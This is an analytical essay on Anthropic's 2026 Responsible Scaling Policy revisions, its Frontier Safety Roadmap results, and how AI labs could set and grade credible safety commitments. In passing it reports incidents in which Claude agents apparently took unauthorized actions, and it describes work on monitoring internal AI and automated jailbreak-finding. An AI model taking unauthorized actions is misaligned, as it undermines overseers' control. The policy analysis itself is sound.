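Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language from version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. Its main argument was that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic added that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its unfinished ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards loosely enough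 to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic divided its Responsible Scaling Policy into what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most for models that could automate AI research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a hostile government could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that even a malicious chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to finish some experimental security projects, log and monitor its AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks. It would have to do far more to meet its own recommendations, and it says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

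GovAI points out that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. Anthropic also promised to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards. But it dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, its term for those that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one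 careless competitor.

The new policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must say how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally, and whether their benefits justify the risk. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its analysis of misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Karnofsky thinks staff will find it easier to be honest in these reports now that an alarming conclusion no longer commits the company to a pause.

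Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In version 3.1, in early April, it clarified that the automated-research threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity, and that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, redefined the automated-research threshold again and required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report. It also guaranteed the fully unredacted version to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance had received it. Anthropic last updated the policy's web page on December 2, when version 3.4 was still current.

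### The Roadmap's first results

Anthropic lists its ambitious but achievable goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Karnofsky says that for each goal, the company asked who would have to take part, whether those people thought it was doable, and in what circumstances Anthropic might regret committing to it. Anthropic allows itself to change the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious simply because it can't carry it out. Its online archive, *Previous goals*, preserves the original wording, so anyone can compare the goals with what the company later reported.

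| Goal | First target date | New date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on policies for retaining customers' data | April 1, 2026 | None | Finished on March 29; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Two projects under way by April 2 |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Anthropic called it complete on July 8 |
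| First moonshot, phase 1: study of extreme security measures | May 15, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical controls |
| Second moonshot: prototype for verifying which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None | Anthropic called it broadly achieved "in full" |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its constitution | October 1, 2026 | None | Anthropic retired it on October 19, with one part done less extensively than intended |
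| Internal method that finds jailbreaks better than outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | None | Finished on October 6, 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything": central records and AI monitoring of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| A strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | None | Open; Anthropic added two areas on October 19 |
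| Proposal on government support for embedded evaluators (added October 19) | December 15, 2026 | None | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation for not publishing one (added October 19) | January 15, 2027 | None | Open |

Seven of these goals have ended. On a strict count, Anthropic met four of them (57%) as first written and on time, allowing a day's grace for the launch of the moonshots. A generous count would add the policy proposals, which Anthropic called complete a week after the target date, and the security study, which it postponed by four and a half months, for a total of six (86%).

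Anthropic has not said what hit rate it expects from "ambitious, yet achievable" goals, but about 70% would be a natural reading. A lab with seven independent goals, each with a 70% chance of being met, would meet four or fewer about 35% of the time and six or more about 33% of the time, so Anthropic's results are consistent with that rate under either grading. If each goal had a 90% chance, the lab would meet four or fewer only about one time in forty, so the results under strict grading fit less well with near-certain promises. Seven goals are too few to show much more, and for now the score depends most on the choice of grader.

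For some goals, Anthropic also described its confidence in words. It was "highly confident" of completing two modest tasks, writing the data report and starting the moonshots, and it did both. It had only "moderate confidence" in its jailbreak-finding method, which was a research problem, but it finished almost three months early. The company tested an automated system on eight questions from its bug bounties, which are contests that pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, against three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months. This result is the Roadmap's best evidence for Karnofsky's view, because a lab that promised only what it was sure of would have left the goal out. However, the goal also covered chemical weapons, and the reported comparison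 used only Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

The alignment goal is harder to grade. Anthropic kept Claude's constitution public and up to date. It also regularly used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments, which it had been only moderately confident of achieving. It fell short on red-teaming its alignment arguments, or trying to show that they are wrong, even though it had declared high confidence in the parts of the assessments that did not involve interpretability. Anthropic said it retired the goal to have time to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective. That may be true, but it also seems to have done what it said it would strive to avoid, by leaving the red-teaming unfinished and then removing the goal.

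The postponed security study turned out better. Phase 1 required only an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The freedom to reschedule seems to have helped, since a lab bound to the May date might have rushed out a thin report to avoid missing it.

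A more serious test came on November 10, when Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic had expected to finish most of its Roadmap goals before AI reached roughly this point, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. It had finished several, but it warned in the same filing that it might "lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude took over more of its work. The goal that addresses this danger most directly, "eyes on everything", was not due until January 1. The gap may do no harm, since Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. But the Roadmap doesn't require Anthropic to wait for the monitoring if it is late.

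### What research on goals suggests

Psychologists have tested Karnofsky's idea about effort on individuals many times. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of this work in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002). Across several meta-analyses, people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. Harder goals also led to better performance than easier ones, by 0.52 to 0.82 standard deviations. Performance levelled off or fell only when people reached the limit of their ability or lost commitment to the goal.

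These results support setting hard goals, but the goals that produce the most effort may be harder than "achievable" suggests. Experimenters often set the difficult goal at a level that only about one participant in ten can reach. A lab that cared only about effort might therefore publish goals that it expected to miss and that nobody could sensibly rely on.

Locke and Latham also write that when people are paid only if they reach a very difficult goal, they set lower goals and perform worse once they see that they won't get the bonus. Paying them for each piece of progress avoids the problem. Anthropic's old policy attached an all-or-nothing penalty, a pause, to standards that staff thought they could not meet, and Karnofsky's account of the lost urgency fits the pattern well.

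Most of this research concerns individuals doing short tasks with a clear score. The effects are smaller on complex tasks, and a demanding performance target can make people do worse while they are still learning a task. Goals to learn something usually work better at that stage. Much alignment research is also at that stage, so a lab might do better to promise to find out whether a method works than to promise that it will.

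Google labels its goals to show which ones other people may rely on. *Measure What Matters* (2018), by the investor John Doerr, reprints the company's internal guidance on objectives and key results, its system for setting goals and grading them from 0 to 1. Google expects teams to score 1.0 on a "committed" objective. They must move staff and change schedules to deliver it, and explain any shortfall. For "aspirational" objectives, Google expects an average of 0.7, with wide variation.

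The 0.7 score measures how much of its objectives a team completes, rather than the chance that it finishes them. A team that completed 70% of each of ten objectives would average 0.7 without finishing any of them. Anthropic's largest security goal also allows for partial completion, since Anthropic will meet it by completing "a strong majority" of the list. Readers who treat 70% as the chance of meeting such goals could therefore overestimate the chance of complete success or underestimate partial progress.

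Google warns in its guidance against confusing commitments with aspirations. If a team labels a commitment as an aspiration, it may not take the work seriously enough to change its other priorities. If it labels an aspiration as a commitment, people who see no way to deliver it become defensive, and the team may take staff away from real commitments to chase it. Karnofsky complains that Anthropic treated an aspiration as a commitment in the case of ASL-4, while his critics think that it treated commitments as aspirations in version 3.0.

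### What still binds a release decision

Zvi Mowshowitz had already complained that the Roadmap's goals are not commitments. He also objects that almost nothing in the new policy now binds Anthropic when it decides whether to release a model. The policy's text largely supports his objection. If Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, it has to report the failure in its next Risk Report, but it doesn't have to delay anything. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. GovAI thinks it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

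Karnofsky replies that the old promise did not bind companies much either. He does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He thinks the pressure came mostly from staff knowing that leadership had publicly declared a goal, and that this pressure remains. People who miss a Roadmap goal will embarrass the company, annoy their managers and see the result in their performance reviews. He admits that this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training new models, but hopes that more specific and realistic goals will compensate. He also concedes that the flexibility that lets a lab do the right thing also lets it do nothing. If other companies publish weak Roadmaps, he expects outsiders to compare them with better ones.

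Anthropic has since held models back without a rigid promise to do so. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) described similar steps at OpenAI but noted that neither company was stopping. In November, Amodei announced a pause in general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He added that the company had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

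These delays are evidence that a lab can wait without a binding promise. But Anthropic decided for itself that its filters fell short, and it will decide when they are good enough. A binding promise would have required it to publish the standard in advance, so that outsiders could tell whether it had improved the filters or lowered the standard. It could still publish a standard for a single release, without promising to meet every standard that future models might need.

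### Self-grading and candour

GovAI's main worry about the new documents is that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", because the company sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, describes an experiment in which people made words from sets of letters and scored their own work. Those with specific goals overstated their results more often than those told to do their best, especially when they had just missed the goal. This doesn't mean Anthropic has overstated anything, and it volunteered some unflattering details about its alignment and security goals. But phrases like "broadly achieved" tend to describe near misses, where self-grading is least reliable.

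An outside reviewer has already disagreed with one of Anthropic's assessments. In August the company wrote that the pace of its AI progress had less than doubled, and that doubling would meet its automated-research threshold. METR saw the private version of the report and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report alone made the question look less close. Nobody outside Anthropic reviews its assessments of the Roadmap in this way. The policy provides for a yearly outside review, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could grade the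 goals too, at little extra cost.

Despite this worry, GovAI came to support the change. It saw three options for Anthropic. The company could keep its promise to pause and honour it, but then it would fall behind and, in Anthropic's view, lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. GovAI preferred the last option because it thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

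The argument is persuasive if Anthropic would not have paused. If there was even a modest chance that it would, dropping the promise gave up some protection. GovAI also fears that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Karnofsky thinks little is lost if they do, since he doubts they would have paused either. He adds that regulators who hear a lab admit what it won't do alone may conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies.

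Anthropic had options between an unlimited promise to pause and a list of revisable goals. GovAI suggests that the company could commit to minimum staffing or spending for the work on its Roadmap, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could promise either of these with much more confidence than it could promise results, because both depend almost entirely on its own decisions. Neither would guarantee that a safeguard worked or arrived on time.

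## The view that labs should promise only what they are nearly sure to keep

When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, some critics objected less to the change than to the original promise. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the company should not have made promises it would so foreseeably break. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions that April, thanked the company for its honesty but held that a lab must still answer for making a promise it was always going to break. On this view, a lab should promise only what it is nearly sure to do and describe everything else as a plan.

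These critics still want labs to be careful. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models and campaign for a pause, but he doesn't think an old promise that it made by mistake should be the reason it pauses.

Some people at Anthropic hold a similar view. Drake Thomas, an employee, thinks almost nobody should make permanent, unconditional commitments in most situations. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and that he keeps a private document about them. But he has "very low confidence" that he could define them well in advance, so he doesn't want the company to commit to a pause.

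None of these people says what probability counts as "nearly sure". Statisticians and inventory managers have long had a method for choosing such a probability, but nobody seems to have applied it to AI labs' promises.

### Why a promise has to hold

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that someone cannot abandon, or can abandon only with significant loss. A commitment is credible if others believe the person will follow through. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, adds that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when conditions are bad, since almost anyone can keep one when it is easy.

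Suppose an electricity company will let a new model help run its network only once the lab has finished a certain safeguard. The company can book its engineers for the promised month if the lab's date is 95% reliable, but if it is only 50% reliable, the company has to prepare for two outcomes and gains little from having a date.

Habryka says that people planned around Anthropic's security promises. When he argued that China would steal the weights of any powerful American model, people often replied that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how hard the weights were to protect.

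There is little evidence for this. Another commenter had discussed the same level of security with funders and policy researchers but had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific accounts of who relied on which promise.

A broken promise can also make a lab's other promises less useful. Ruben Bloom, a colleague of Habryka's, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When that stopped being true, people pointed him to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic later loosened too. After the February change, Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models. Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending", even though a report is far easier to deliver than a pause.

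In a simple model, breaking a promise lowers trust in a lab more than keeping one raises it. Suppose outsiders think a lab is equally likely to be careful, keeping 95% of its promises, or careless, keeping 50%. They expect it to keep its next promise with 72.5% probability. If the lab breaks that promise, they should raise their estimate that it is careless to 91% and give the following promise only a 54% chance of being kept. If the lab had kept the promise, they would have given the following one about an 80% chance. After one breach, the lab has to keep four promises in a row to regain the trust it had at the start.

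### How sure is sure enough

The lab in the earlier example expects to finish a safeguard in six months. Let *m* be the harm from each month it finishes after the promised date, and *s* the harm from each month it finishes before. Finishing early does harm because people who could have used the safeguard sooner planned for the later date.

Now suppose the lab moves its promised date back by one day. If it was going to be late anyway, this saves a day's worth of *m*. If it was going to be on time, it adds a day's worth of *s*. Writing *p* for the chance of being on time, the lab should keep moving the date back as long as (1 − *p*) × *m* is greater than *p* × *s*. The two are equal when

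*p* = *m* / (*m* + *s*).

The statistician Tilmann Gneiting discusses the general result in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). When errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, and the harm from both grows steadily with the size of the error, the best single forecast is a percentile. Shopkeepers use the same rule to decide how many newspapers to order when they can't return unsold ones.

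A lab should promise a date later than its median estimate only if missing the date by a month does more harm than setting it a month too late. If the two do equal harm, it should promise the median, which is six months away. If missing the date does nine times as much harm, it should promise the date it has a 90% chance of meeting, which is 11.4 months away.

A lab that considers only harm to itself will tend to choose too early a date. Suppose each late month does 1 unit of harm to the lab and 8 to everyone else combined, while each month of slack does 0.5 to the lab and 0.5 to everyone else combined. The lab would aim for 67% confidence and announce a date 7.4 months away if it counted only harm to itself, but it would aim for 90% if it counted harm to everyone.

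The answer changes if a miss does the same damage however late the safeguard is. A headline saying that a lab broke its promise, for example, may do about as much damage when the safeguard is a week late as when it is a year late. Moving the date back then helps only by making a miss less likely. At 11.4 months, an extra month lowers the chance of a miss by about three percentage points and adds, on average, 0.9 months of slack. The extra month is worth adding only if a miss is at least as bad as about 29 months of slack.

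| Confidence level | Date to promise | Right if each month late costs as much as | Right if any miss, however long, costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 1 month of slack | 4 months of slack |
| 80% | 9.1 months | 4 months of slack | 13 months of slack |
| 90% | 11.4 months | 9 months of slack | 29 months of slack |
| 95% | 13.7 months | 19 months of slack | 63 months of slack |
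| 99% | 19.2 months | 99 months of slack | 357 months of slack |

Most real promises carry both a penalty that grows with each month of delay and a fixed penalty for missing the date at all. If each month late is nine times as bad as a month of slack, and any miss is as bad as a further ten months of slack, the best date to promise is about 12.3 months away, which the lab is 92% confident of meeting. If the penalty is purely fixed, a lab that has missed the date loses nothing more by taking another year, so it has less reason to hurry.

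Some promises, such as a promise to pause in certain circumstances, have no deadline that a lab could push back, so the lab can only choose whether to make them. If outsiders gain 1 unit by relying on a promise that the lab keeps and lose 9 by relying on one that it breaks, the promise helps them on average only if the lab is more than 90% likely to keep it. By this test, Anthropic should not have given the impression that it would pause if its own staff thought a pause was unlikely. The test leaves out any extra effort that a promise inspires, and inspiring that effort is the main reason to make promises that are hard to keep.

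### Ten promises need more confidence than one

If a lab makes ten independent promises and has a 90% chance of keeping each one, it has about a 35% chance of keeping them all. That rises to about 60% if the chance for each promise is 95%, and to about 90% if it is 99%. If one breach is enough to damage trust in everything else the lab says, the chance of keeping every promise matters more than the average chance of keeping each one.

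To be highly confident in every promise, a lab has to set later dates. If all ten promises were like the six-month safeguard, raising confidence in each from 90% to 99% would move every date from 11.4 months away to 19.2. If the lab instead made only three promises, it would need about 96.5% confidence in each for a 90% chance of keeping them all, and could promise dates about 15 months away.

Shared risks raise the chance of a perfect record above these figures. If each of ten promises has a 90% chance of being kept, and the only threat is a budget cut that would break all ten, the chance of keeping them all is also 90%. The lab's true chance lies between 35% and 90%. The lab can't tell where by assessing each promise separately, because the answer depends on which events could break several at once.

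### Plans usually run late

All of this assumes that when a lab says it is 90% confident, it is right nine times in ten. People are usually much too optimistic about their own work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, describes a 1995 study in which the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students for dates by which they thought they had a 50%, 75% and 99% chance of finishing their academic projects. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

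Psychologists call this tendency the planning fallacy. People expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) give the example of the Channel Tunnel. Its builders predicted that it would cost £4.9 billion and that trains would run between London and Paris from June 1993. By the time of the article, the expected cost was at least £10 billion and the opening had slipped to May 1994. *Backward planning*, an article that tests one possible cure, notes that researchers have found the same bias in many personal, academic and work tasks.

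A lab therefore can't get a safe date just by asking its engineers for a pessimistic one. More than half of the students missed even their 99% dates, which were meant to be pessimistic. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends that planners ask how long similar projects took and ignore whatever seems special about the new one. Better still, they can ask an experienced outsider, who knows fewer details and often predicts more accurately.

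A lab might look up its last twenty security projects and divide the time each one took by the time its team had predicted. Suppose eighteen of the twenty took at most 2.2 times as long as predicted. The lab would then multiply a new six-month prediction by 2.2 and promise to finish within 13.2 months, with roughly 90% confidence. Evaluators inside the lab could do this calculation, since they have no stake in an early date.

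The lab should also avoid setting the date in a meeting. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported experiments in which people who estimated a completion time together were more optimistic than people who estimated alone. People in groups concentrated on their own skills and their team-mates' abilities. The researchers suggested collecting individual forecasts and combining them.

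These remedies work best for the kinds of projects a lab has done before. Many labs have tightened access to their servers, for example, so there are past projects to compare. But nobody has yet shown that a highly capable model is safe to run unsupervised, so a lab has no record from which to estimate a date it is 90% likely to meet. It could still promise to spend a given amount on the problem or to publish what it finds.

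### How builders and engineers do it

Governments already use percentiles to budget for large projects. Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI compared planned and actual costs for Britain's Department for Transport in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). For a rail project, they advised adding 40% to the planners' cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, 57% for an 80% chance and 68% for a 90% chance.

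NASA's policy is generally to commit publicly to a cost and schedule that it has a 70% chance of meeting, while its project managers often work to a tighter plan with about a 50% chance. Senior officials hold the difference in reserve so that managers can't simply spend it. By the formula above, 70% is right if an overrun is a little over twice as bad as the same amount of unused reserve. A safety promise that other people rely on for protection would usually call for higher confidence.

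Internet companies do the same with reliability. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), engineers at Google describe promising customers that a service will be available 99.9% of the time each quarter, while setting a stricter target internally. The public figure allows about two hours and ten minutes of downtime in 90 days. If the internal target were 99.95%, engineers would have to act after 65 minutes, before the company had broken its promise to customers.

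Promising less than you deliver can lead people to rely on more than you promised. The same book gives the example of Chubby, an internal Google service that failed so rarely that other teams built systems that assumed it never would. Google began deliberately shutting it down from time to time to prevent this. Cautious wording also gives little protection if staff routinely describe a commitment as stronger than it is. Anthropic's policy included an escape clause, but Habryka says that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

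Anthropic deliberately made one cautious promise. Version 3.0 of its policy required outside review of its Risk Reports only once its models reached a very high level of capability. Karnofsky writes that the company wanted regular reviews as soon as possible and that the first was already under way. But few organisations had both the expertise and the independence needed, and Anthropic did not want to be bound to a review that nobody suitable could carry out. He hoped that the later deadline would still push staff to gain experience early. He admits that the threshold should ideally have been lower, and that it was set where it was partly for lack of time.

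### What cautious promises lose

A lab can most easily be sure of keeping its promises by promising very little. For example, Anthropic has a goal of publishing a proposal on the pace of AI, or else an explanation, which leaves outsiders with almost no idea what they will get. If critics grade labs only on the share of promises they keep, the lab that promises least will score best. A fairer scorecard would list the same important safeguards for every lab and rank a safeguard that was never promised below one that was promised and delivered late.

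Vague promises are a different problem, since nobody can tell what would count as keeping them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the 2023 pledges often didn't make clear what a company had to do. Even so, companies scored an average of only 17% on protecting model weights. The paper recommends that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. A lab could address the second point in advance by stating how likely it would be to do the work without a promise. If the lab says 99%, outsiders know that the promise is reliable and that it has changed very little.

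Caution can also hide what a lab is trying to do. In May 2026 Anthropic decided not to set a dated goal for improving how it retains customers' data, although it had started a major project on this. It said its internal processes would provide enough pressure. Even if they do, outsiders have no date to compare with the result. Regulators lose information too. Karnofsky argues that it is easier for governments to require what labs already do, and Mowshowitz replies that this is a reason for labs to commit to more.

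The most serious objection is that a loose deadline makes people work more slowly. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch describe an experiment in which people proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found more errors and handed in their work with less delay than those with one deadline at the end. If the same is true in a lab, announcing a later date makes the lab less likely to finish by any given date, including the one it announced.

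Suppose staff relax, and the median finishing time moves a third of the way from six months towards the promised date. If the lab promises 11.4 months, the median slips to 7.8 months and the chance of keeping the promise falls from 90% to about 78%. Choosing a later date would slow the work further, so the lab would have to promise 20.7 months to get back to 90%, and the median would then be almost 11 months. If the median moved only a tenth of the way, promising 12.7 months would be enough. If it moved more than about 53% of the way, no date would give 90% confidence.

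NASA and Google deal with this by keeping a tighter target inside the organisation. A lab could tell its staff to aim for six months and promise the public 11.4 months. The internal target will have less force, though, if everyone knows that missing it has no consequences. Keeping it secret also loses some of the pressure that Karnofsky saw when leadership publicly declared the jailbreak goal.

### Publishing a floor and an estimate together

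A lab can avoid much of this loss by publishing both dates. It could give six months as its best estimate for finishing the safeguard, with a 50% chance of meeting that date, and promise to finish within 11.4 months, with a 90% chance. Staff would still have a public target that is hard to meet, and outsiders would know both what the lab is aiming for and what it has promised. The 90% must account for the chance that the lab changes its mind as well as the chance that the work runs late, since either would hurt an outsider who relied on the promise.

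Anthropic's Roadmap already gives rough estimates of this kind, but in phrases such as "moderate confidence", which have no agreed meaning. Numbers would make it clearer how surprising a missed goal is. Anthropic had "high confidence" in meeting its alignment red-teaming goal and fell short, which is mildly surprising if the phrase meant 75% and much more surprising if it meant 97%.

Mowshowitz accepts that a lab can combine commitments with aspirations, as long as some of the commitments really are hard. A hard commitment therefore needs a consequence if the lab misses it. For example, the lab could agree not to release its next model until it has either finished a promised safeguard or had its board approve a public explanation of the delay. The lab also needs to say in advance what counts as finished and who decides.

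Two dates could also confuse people. A newspaper may report the six-month date as a promise and call the lab dishonest for missing it. The lab can reduce this risk by saying from the start that it expects to miss about half of its best estimates, and by reporting those misses routinely. This would also help with Karnofsky's complaint that people treat every loosening as dishonourable, because the lab could revise an estimate freely without changing the floor.

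Outsiders could then check the probabilities. If a lab gives each of ten promises a 90% chance of being kept, and those estimates are accurate, it would keep six or fewer only about 1% of the time.

| Promises kept out of ten | Chance if the lab really keeps 90% | Chance if it really keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | 1% | 35% |
| Seven | 6% | 27% |
| Eight | 19% | 23% |
| Nine | 39% | 12% |
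| Ten | 35% | 3% |

If a lab claims 90% confidence but keeps six or fewer of ten promises, that is strong evidence that it was overconfident. Ten promises are too few to catch every overconfident lab, though, because one that really keeps 70% of its promises would keep seven or more about 65% of the time. With twenty promises, that lab would keep 14 or fewer about 58% of the time, compared with about 1% for a lab that really keeps 90%. Seven of Anthropic's Roadmap goals ended in eight months, and at that rate one lab would produce twenty results in about two years. These probabilities assume that the promises are independent, so a grader should check whether several failures had one cause.

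The best estimates need checking too, because a lab could pad them to look punctual. If they are true medians, the lab should beat about five out of ten estimates. It would beat nine or more of the ten by luck only about 1% of the time.

Graders can also use how early or late each result was. Under the rule that Gneiting describes, they could give a lab 9 points for each month after its 90% date and 1 point for each month before it, where lower scores are better. A lab gets the lowest expected score by stating the date it thinks it has a 90% chance of meeting. For the best estimate, graders would give 1 point for each month early or late. Suppose a lab's 90% date for a safeguard is 11.4 months and its best estimate is six months. If it finished in month eight, it would score 3.4 on the 90% date and 2 on the estimate. If it finished in month 13, it would score 14.4 and 7. Nobody should tie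 bonuses to these scores, because staff could improve them by holding back work they finished early.

A lab could still cheat by choosing its promises carefully. If it made nine promises it was certain to keep and one it was certain to break, and called each 90% likely, it would keep nine in ten. Its record would look honest even if the broken promise was the only one that mattered. Outsiders can make this harder by choosing some of the subjects the lab must address. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could name the safeguards they consider most important and ask the lab for a floor and an estimate on each.

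## How many commitments labs have kept, missed or rewritten

A lab can start estimating its chance of keeping a promise from how often labs have kept similar ones. Nobody has a complete list, but the broadest evidence comes from a study of companies' pledges to the White House, a count of who met a deadline agreed in Seoul, and an index that grades companies twice a year. A few well-documented cases help explain why promises fail.

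### What companies could show for their White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments of 2023. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, for a total of 480 scores. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and all four settled the rest by discussion.

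OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average score was 52% in the published version and varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
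| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Applying AI to major social problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because of one company's score. The paper's summary lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17%. The detailed scores give Palantir all three available points, each a yes-or-no judgment, which raises the average to 23%.

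A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found a public document showing that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if they found none. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have guarded its model weights well and still scored 0 because it published no evidence. Companies that kept 80% of their promises and published evidence for two-thirds of those would score 53%, the same as companies that kept 60% and published evidence for almost nine in ten of those.

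The low score for rewarding outsiders, with eight companies at zero, is more telling. A reward scheme hardly works if outsiders don't know about it, so a company that says nothing about one probably doesn't have one.

Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many make no models that produce either. Among the eight companies that do, the average was 84%. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The study therefore doesn't show how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour.

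The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of those ten were a poor fit for the pledges. For example, companies that mostly don't develop models had still promised to protect model weights.

### The Seoul deadline

The promise made in Seoul is easier to grade, because anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies that had not already published one would do so before the summit in France, which opened on February 10, 2025.

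The early-2025 list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes ten of the original sixteen signatories (63%): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its own devices. Four more companies signed after Seoul, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had also published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve out of twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the same total.

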